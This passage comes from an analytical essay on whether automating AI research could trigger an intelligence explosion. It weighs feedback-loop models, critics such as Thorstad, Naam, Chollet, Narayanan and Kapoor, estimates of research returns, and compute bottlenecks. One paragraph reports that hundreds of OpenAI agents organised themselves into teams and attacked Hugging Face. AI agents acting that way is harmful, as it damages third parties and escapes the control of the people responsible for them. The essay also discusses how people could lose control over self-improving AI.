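
The software loop could be the fastest because its main delay is the few months it takes to train a new frontier model, and smaller improvements to an existing model take much less time. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Forethought estimates that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year, and new factories take years to build. Companies will probably also automate software research first, because much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from one specialist to another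 outside the AI companies, and chip production needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Forethought puts the chance of continued acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. The last figure is highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, even without improvements in their design. These estimates are judgments, and they assume full automation with no interference from regulation or war.

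Two feedback loops can also sustain acceleration together when each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose that each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. AI labour depends on efficiency multiplied by computing power, so together the loops produce 1.2 further doublings of AI labour, and acceleration requires more than one. Delays in making chips would still limit the pace.

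Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. It converts improvements into equivalent increases in computing power and counts each thousandfold increase as one jump the size of that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Software could provide about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production another two, or up to five if people captured all the sun's energy from space. So even if a software explosion failed, there would be a lot of room for a slower one driven by chips. The slower one would probably also spread power more widely, since the owners of chip factories and heavy industry would be involved.

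*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of fields in which progress in each helps research in the others. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential when the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

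The infinity isn't a literal forecast, and the six years depend on how strong the model's loops are. The more believable result is that a little automation in other fields could be enough to make progress speed itself up. That result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks those will be. The agreement among these works isn't independent confirmation, since Tom Davidson is an author of all four of the main ones: his paper with Eth, Forethought's, the network model, and the paper by Chan and colleagues.

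## The view that progress will slow or stay gradual

People doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen for different reasons, and they don't all doubt the same thing. Thorstad and Naam think AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks intelligence depends so much on its surroundings that no system can improve without limit by working on itself. All three arguments are about what AI will be able to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue mainly that better AI will take decades to change the world, which could be true even if its abilities grew explosively. None of these arguments requires AI to stop improving, and Naam expects it to improve very fast.

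### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad rejects the ambitious claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would keep accelerating for that long afterwards, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

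Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Growth this fast for this long would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. After inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process, as when an algorithm gets only ten times faster because a tenth of it can't be sped up.
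- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of an explosion don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says Turing's ability to design machines was only slightly above average, but that small advantage made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also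 have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version has a simple formula:

growth of intelligence = design effort / difficulty

If AI does the work of improving AI, and an AI with twice the intelligence supplies twice the effort, intelligence grows exponentially as long as the difficulty of improving it stays constant. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming instead that the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, where *I* is the AI's intelligence. Growth is then proportional to *I*², and in his example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He infers the falling difficulty from the history of computing, where he supposes that capacity kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort actually increased, and that by 2014,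 keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

This is a good objection to Bostrom, but the same figures don't show that a feedback loop would die out. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of transistor counts, a return of about five, and the loop in Jones's equation accelerates whenever the return is above one. Although chip design got much harder, progress would still have accelerated if better chips had been able to do the research themselves. Both sides can therefore accept that ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson do, and they argue that feedback could outweigh this effect.

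Thorstad's other reasons are also compatible with faster progress than he suggests. In his example of a bottleneck, a process becomes only ten times faster, but that would still fit ten years of progress into one. In Eth and Davidson's slowing case, years of gains could arrive within months even with returns below one. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is strong against the prospect of machines as far above people as people are above mice, but much weaker against the prospect of a few years of progress in a few months, which governments would have to deal with first.

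Thorstad's point about linear gains has held up less well. He invited believers in an explosion to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR published such a measure, its time horizon, a year after the journal accepted his paper. But Ord's warning about scales applies to both sides, since a steady gain in chess rating is exponential on another scale. A few fast months wouldn't refute Thorstad, but he would be clearly wrong if progress kept accelerating through many doublings without any growth in the numbers of people or chips.

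In the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad argues for working on present problems such as poverty, disease and authoritarianism instead of speculative scenarios. That advice depends on whether the modest kind of intelligence explosion is unlikely too, and his paper gives fewer reasons to believe that it is.

### Naam's rapid progress without a runaway

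Naam makes a more recent case in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and he concedes much more than Thorstad. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. He thinks AI is already superhuman at games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers. But he doubts that even full automation of AI research would lead to runaway progress toward general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

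Naam thinks each step forward takes more resources than the last, and he estimates that today's feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He also finds that AI companies get surprisingly little out of large increases in AI labour. According to his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This comparison somewhat understates AI's contribution, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips are available, and AI may have made each experiment better. Still, it suggests that a hundred times as much AI work produces far less than a hundred times as much research.

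The follow-up is about whether millions of AI workers could make up for these diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of workers raised to some power, extra workers add very little output when the exponent is small, as this table shows.

| Exponent | Workers needed to double output | Output from 1,000 times the workers | Output from a million times the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
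| 0.5 | 4 times | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2-fold | 4-fold |

Eth and Davidson's guess about the initial jump in speed is close to the row for 0.2. Naam thinks every row overstates the gains in solving harder problems, as opposed to solving many problems at once. He finds that in the clearest experiments with large teams of AI agents, each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the previous one did. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding computing power and agents to a problem will bring more and more waste and repetition.

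The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's announcement in September that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Naam rightly replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed, but his own evidence may soon be out of date. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that earlier attempts at cooperation worked poorly, but that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Results from agents without this training may not predict how well agents with it will cooperate. Naam says he will need to adjust his view as evidence comes in.

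Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a more general reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that mathematicians couldn't. Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics, because it rewards persistence and combining ideas from different areas, and because AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. If so, today's low scores on research tasks are a poor guide to how well AI will do later. But the comparison with mathematics is doubtful. Checking whether a research question was worth a month of a company's computing power is much harder than checking whether code runs faster, and the conceptual breakthroughs that Naam thinks are missing are probably also hard to check.

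Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of progress speeding up. The best evidence against this is METR's November finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If the spending explains most of the acceleration, Naam could still be right, since he expects progress to get more expensive. One doubling is also far from runaway progress. A better test of his view would be whether progress keeps accelerating in a period when spending doesn't.

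### Chollet's case that intelligence can't grow alone

Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. The essay now circulates as a Lifeboat Foundation repost with a more cautious title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He objects to the idea that intelligence is contained in a brain or a program, where its owner could increase it. His argument doesn't depend on how hard research is.

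In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most of what people call human intelligence is outside their heads, in the accumulated knowledge and tools of their civilisation. A much better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve less than Good imagined. As evidence, Chollet observes that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

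No single brain has designed a modern jet engine from scratch either, but companies of engineers do it regularly. If intelligence belongs to civilisations more than to individuals, as Chollet says, then what individuals have achieved alone isn't the right evidence. An AI company that runs millions of copies of a model, gives them humanity's written knowledge and lets them work with human researchers is much more like a small civilisation than a lone genius. Chollet's picture of intelligence may even support the case for an intelligence explosion, because it suggests that a large population of cooperating AI workers could achieve far more than any of them could alone.

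His later explanation avoids this problem. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. His example is science, which builds on its own results but, he argues, does not progress exponentially. This argument is better than the one about lone brains, but more limited. It gives a reason to expect that a speed-up will run into the next obstacle, but no estimate of how far it will get first.

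Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a version of this argument using a computer simulation. Agents look for improvements by testing hypotheses, and an agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of a random one. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however difficult the problem. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

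The limits come partly from the design of the simulation. A more intelligent agent in it can choose better from a given set of ideas, but it can't think of a new idea or invent a quicker test, both of which are a large part of what good scientists do. The difference between slow and fast tests is more informative. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital, although its experiments take time and chips. So the environment may hold back biology and manufacturing for years but do little to prevent a burst of progress in AI itself.

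It would count against Chollet's view if an AI kept improving greatly while its surroundings stayed the same, with no new chips, tools or data from people. Games and formal mathematics come closest, but only because a computer can supply the whole environment. Chollet has also given critics something to measure, by defining intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience. If AI systems began to learn unfamiliar tasks from less and less experience, and used that ability to build successors that learned even faster, it would be hard to say that only their surroundings had improved.

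### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor named their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" is misleading, because they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. Their view doesn't depend on AI being weak, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they warned that people who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it.

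The view that AI progress will stay gradual depends on separating three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. A hospital may have to test a new diagnostic model, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't necessarily make any of that faster. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says there are so many bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, good or bad, that the effects will take decades.

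There is some evidence for this gap. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, thinks machines have overtaken people at most mental tasks, yet he finds the world much the same. In programming, according to Narayanan, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need software engineers. The companies release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in AI research, with AI doing any task that people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks.

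On this view, the work between tasks slows progress, and Narayanan thinks this is good because it keeps people in control. He also doubts that AI-written papers and code speed up science. Individual researchers have long been getting more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has slowed. AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone gets ideas from the same few models.

Some of this work between tasks may not stay with people for long, however. *The Dot and the Swarm*, a One Useful Thing post by someone who teaches managers, retracts his prediction that people would need to organise teams of AI agents much as they build companies. It says AI learned to do the organising too. Coordination was the kind of vague, hard-to-specify work that seemed likely to remain human. One mistaken prediction doesn't show that every such job will go the same way, but it makes the assumption of a permanent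 human bottleneck seem less safe.

The argument from slow adoption also applies much better to hospitals than to AI companies. An AI company that builds a better research assistant can start using it the same day, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy, and its staff already know how the system works. Only AI companies need to adopt AI quickly for the feedback loop to work. So AI's abilities could grow explosively inside a few companies while most of the economy had yet to adopt the previous year's models.

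Narayanan now says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, July 2026). He still maintains that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, commenting on Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, he didn't think an explosion was close, but he wrote that people could lose control if AI research became a fully closed loop, with AI building its successors. He thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. So his claim that people can stay in control is partly a forecast, which he doesn't treat as certain, and partly advice.

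Even if people keep the final say, they may not be able to use it well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid change would force the world to make major decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. A committee that has to approve ten years of research in one year still has formal authority, but it will probably approve a lot that it doesn't understand.

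Adoption may also be less gradual than the average suggests. Noahpinion cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, which found that a technology often spreads quickly through a particular use once it is good enough to be worth the money. The overall change can take decades even though it consists of many sudden local ones, in which people can lose their jobs abruptly. It would be a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view if such changes happened in many large industries within the same year or two.

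Their argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting AI. In Luuk's simulation, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a digital setting, which supports the idea that institutions can slow down even very capable AI. But this works only if the agent has to wait for permission. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They organised themselves into teams and divided up the work, and the attack didn't depend on Hugging Face adopting OpenAI's technology.

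## Whether research gains outpace the growing difficulty of research

Both sides can accept that AI research gets harder, but they disagree about whether AI gets better at research even faster. With AI doing all the work on a fixed supply of chips, progress would speed up if each doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of efficiency. Published central estimates run from 0.8 to about 4 doublings, but the figures at both ends come from fields that have little to do with modern AI.

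### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate the returns from periods when people did the work by dividing the time a field's total research effort took to double by the time its efficiency took to double. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Eth and Davidson report the analysis's central estimate of returns as 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Given the nine-month doubling in efficiency, returns of 1.4 would mean that total research effort doubled about every 13 months.

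The same analysis covered four other fields, and Eth and Davidson added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate | Main problem with applying it to today's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs didn't use deep learning |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | It doesn't usually involve deep learning |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Counts of authors may not track real effort |
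| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | It measures savings in data, not computing power |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 | It doesn't usually involve deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | The measure of effort is very rough |

The last estimate compares the typical algorithm's 28% annual improvement on large problems with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The image recognition estimate is the best guide of the six, though early unpublished work at Epoch AI suggested that the returns for language models are at least as high. Chan and colleagues also used returns of about 1.4 in their simulation.

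Even the image recognition estimate depends on the measure of efficiency used. OpenAI's measurements from 2012 to 2019 show training efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every nine. If effort doubled every 13 months, that slower pace would lower the returns to about 0.8, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. The average researcher may also have become better or worse as the field grew. Researchers also had more computing power every year, which may have produced some of the gains that these estimates attribute to their effort.

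Eth and Davidson's best guess is that returns for AI software as a whole are between 1 and 4, though they are highly uncertain. They go above the image recognition figure partly because developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools, and these improvements could double the returns. They think new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could double them again. These adjustments matter more than the choice of field, since together they would raise even the chess estimate to 3.2. But companies also employ people to make these improvements. If the extra gains took extra effort, the returns would rise by less than the adjustments suggest, and might not rise at all.

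Returns above one wouldn't be unusual for a computing technology. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high because factories also got better through practice and larger scale. For AI software, returns somewhat above one seem more likely than not, but the data don't rule out returns below one.

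### The strength of the loop today

These estimates apply to a future in which AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. People still do much of the work, so doubling efficiency currently adds less. To measure today's loop, Cunningham and colleagues break it into links and estimate an elasticity for each. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more computing power makes a model 0.5% better on some scale, the elasticity is 0.5.

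Effects that pass along a chain multiply, so the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities:

*loop strength = returns to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI*

Acceleration sustains itself when the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the numbers of staff and chips. They estimate the effect of better algorithms from the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

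There is almost no data on how much better AI speeds up research, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the effect would have to be to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. A doubling of efficiency comes with a gain of 4.5 points, so that gain must roughly double research productivity. They put the threshold at 15% more productivity for each point. Compounding point by point gives nearer 17%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

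Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, the loop's strength is a little under 0.6.

Small differences in the gain per point compound over 15 points, which is about a year's progress. A gain of 9% a point makes research about 3.6 times as productive, while 15% makes it about 8 times as productive. The loop needs the 8-fold gain to sustain itself. It also can't be assumed to get all 15 points, because larger training runs supply more than half of them. At the current rate, better algorithms alone would add only about seven points a year. At 9% a point, that would make research 1.8 times as productive,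 but it would need to be about three times as productive to maintain the pace.

A loop of this strength would still speed up algorithmic progress substantially. If the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, and researchers never got in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last. Without AI's help, each would take twice as long as the last. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing steadily, Jones's equation implies that the loop would eventually make progress more than twice as fast as that growth alone would. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

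### How firm the 9% is

The figure is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research as a whole, which also depends on experiments. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be 4% per point. Kwa (2026), the lead researcher on METR's time-horizon paper, based his estimate on how much code Anthropic's staff merge instead of on their impressions. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

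An average also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per index point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model say they are 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff claimed for an earlier model a few months before. Whether this means a stronger loop depends on how far apart the two models are on the index. A doubling over five points would be a gain of 15% per point, but over eight points it would be only 9%.

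Company accounts could provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share spent on running AI workers shows how much its research depends on them. From older studies, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If AI workers took a fifth of the budget, one more point would raise research productivity by only 3% to 6%. To reach the threshold, AI workers would have to take half the budget if a point is worth 30% more copies, or all of it if a point is worth 15% more.

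By the same arithmetic, the loop's strength would be between about 1 and 2 if the whole budget went to AI workers. This explains how Eth and Davidson can expect acceleration after full automation while Cunningham and colleagues find too little feedback for it today. Almost no public data exists on the share that now goes to AI workers, though it may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

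But spending more on AI workers doesn't always produce much more research. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to make a small language model train faster. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents were run only once, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the pattern fits the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and that the loop currently depends more on better models than on more copies of the same one.

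In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and only a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether the loop is just below or far below the threshold.

### How Naam's gap could be so much wider

Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it is too weak by a factor of slightly less than two. Their formula can be used to work out which conditions would produce a result as low as Naam's.

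| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | AI's boost to research over 16 points | Loop strength | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.2 | Already strong enough |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold | 0.13 | 7.4 times |

The bottom row falls in the middle of Naam's range and differs from the row with the paper's own inputs in only two ways. It assumes that AI has doubled research productivity instead of quadrupling it, and that research effort is growing much faster than we would estimate from the numbers of staff and chips. Neither assumption is extreme. A twofold boost is the top of the range in METR's survey. Tenfold growth in effort is an illustration, but Cunningham and colleagues accept that effort is probably growing much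 faster now that AI does so much of the coding. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than they assumed.

Naam's evidence mostly supports a smaller boost. OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks without help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Anthropic's figures on its own research show no tasks that AI completed alone. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but the history of computer chips shows that returns to research can be well above one even when that happens.

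The top row uses a newer Epoch AI estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement in how developers build models is included. With that one change, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Across the published inputs, the results range from a loop that sustains itself today to one that is many times too weak. The paper's own inputs give a sensible middle estimate, because the fourfold boost is probably too high and the threefold growth in efficiency may be too low.

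The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how long it will take to close. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from 75% automation (a fourfold gain) to 90% (tenfold) within five index points would raise productivity by 20% a point, well above the threshold. A loop that has been too weak for years could therefore become strong enough within months if AI takes over most of the remaining work. According to Zvi, METR saw no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to stop progress accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

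### Narrow gains and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so a company's AI systems could keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving only slowly at running a business or judging a legal dispute. Treating AI capability as a single number hides this possibility.

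Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capability grows at a steady pace. Computers can already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so more computing power might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms, while other practical abilities need data that doesn't exist yet. Each further doubling of efficiency would then add less to broad capability than the one before.

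The acceleration may be narrow even within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training only 1.8 times as efficient, and even an infinite improvement would only double the overall efficiency. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other parts too. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

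The best evidence of acceleration so far mostly concerns narrow gains. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of what METR examined at Anthropic involved tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Naam doubts that AI's superhuman skill in some narrow fields will spread, partly because today's best models need far more training data than people do and don't learn reliably from experience. Narrow acceleration would therefore fit his main conclusion, though it would refute his estimate of the loop's strength.

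Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is only trying to raise its benchmark scores but discovers a way to learn from far fewer examples. Such a method would help in almost every field. Discoveries like this probably require some of the judgement that narrow systems lack, so the more AI research depends on them, the less likely a purely narrow acceleration is to last.

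The distinction also makes the 15% threshold less reliable. The capabilities index combines many kinds of benchmarks, but the loop depends on skill at AI research. If a company trained a model specifically for that work, research productivity could rise sharply while the index barely changed. Conversely, a model that gained several points from better general knowledge might not speed up research at all.

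### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company. Comparable teams would have the same number of people and chips but different models. The company would measure how much each team improved its algorithms rather than how much code it wrote, because a team can write much more code without discovering anything. The models' scores on the index should be far apart, since a 15% difference is hard to detect among a few research teams. If the models are five points apart, the teams with the better model should achieve about twice as much if the gain is 15% per point, and about 1.5 times as much if it is 9%.

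A similar trial could measure the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers may guess badly, but they would be estimating the returns to research directly.

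Companies could also publish figures they already have. The most useful would be:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing
- the shares of research spending that go on staff, experiments, data and running AI workers, and how fast each is growing
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, with separate figures for narrow optimisation and new research directions
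- how much each improvement helps small models and large ones, since some methods work only at large scale.

Secrecy is an obstacle. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. Budget shares and trial results would help competitors less than the research itself, and they would be easier to interpret than the redacted evidence. Companies would need to repeat the measurements with each major model, because the gain per index point is probably changing and a result from last year's model could soon be wrong.

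## Whether computing power and waiting time hold progress back

Estimates of the returns to research come from years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. But in an explosion driven by software alone, the research workforce would grow enormously while the supply of chips stayed roughly the same. A company's chips can carry out only so many experiments, and each new model takes time to train, so these limits could hold progress back no matter how many AI researchers the company ran.

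### What one slow step does to the whole

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer program can get, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

*overall speed-up* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast as before. Waiting now takes up 92% of the time, so making the AI another ten times faster would only shorten the project to 10.1 days.

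The law assumes that nobody changes how they work. In practice, a team that spends 92% of its time waiting will look for ways to wait less. It can also start other projects while it waits, as long as the company has enough chips for all the experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how much difference this flexibility could make. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to the others. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks and is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit progress. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, research effort can rise at most tenfold, which is Amdahl's limit again. With the moderate flexibility that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. The limit therefore depends on this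 flexibility as well as on the share of tasks that AI can't do.

In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over tasks fast enough and also gets more work out of each chip fast enough. Each condition requires a score above one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, but both ranges are wide and extend below one. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. This figure doesn't account for the chips needed for experiments and training runs, because the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers.

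### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Even if AI did every task, its ideas would still need testing. If a company went from a thousand human researchers to a million AI researchers with the same chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power to run them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

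The objection depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. A shop can replace a cashier with a self-checkout machine, so the two are substitutes. A taxi company with ten cars gains little from a hundredth driver, so cars and drivers are complements. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

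Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so they looked at how far companies switched to it. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages partly from company accounts and partly from sources such as job adverts, and chip prices from rental rates. They had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

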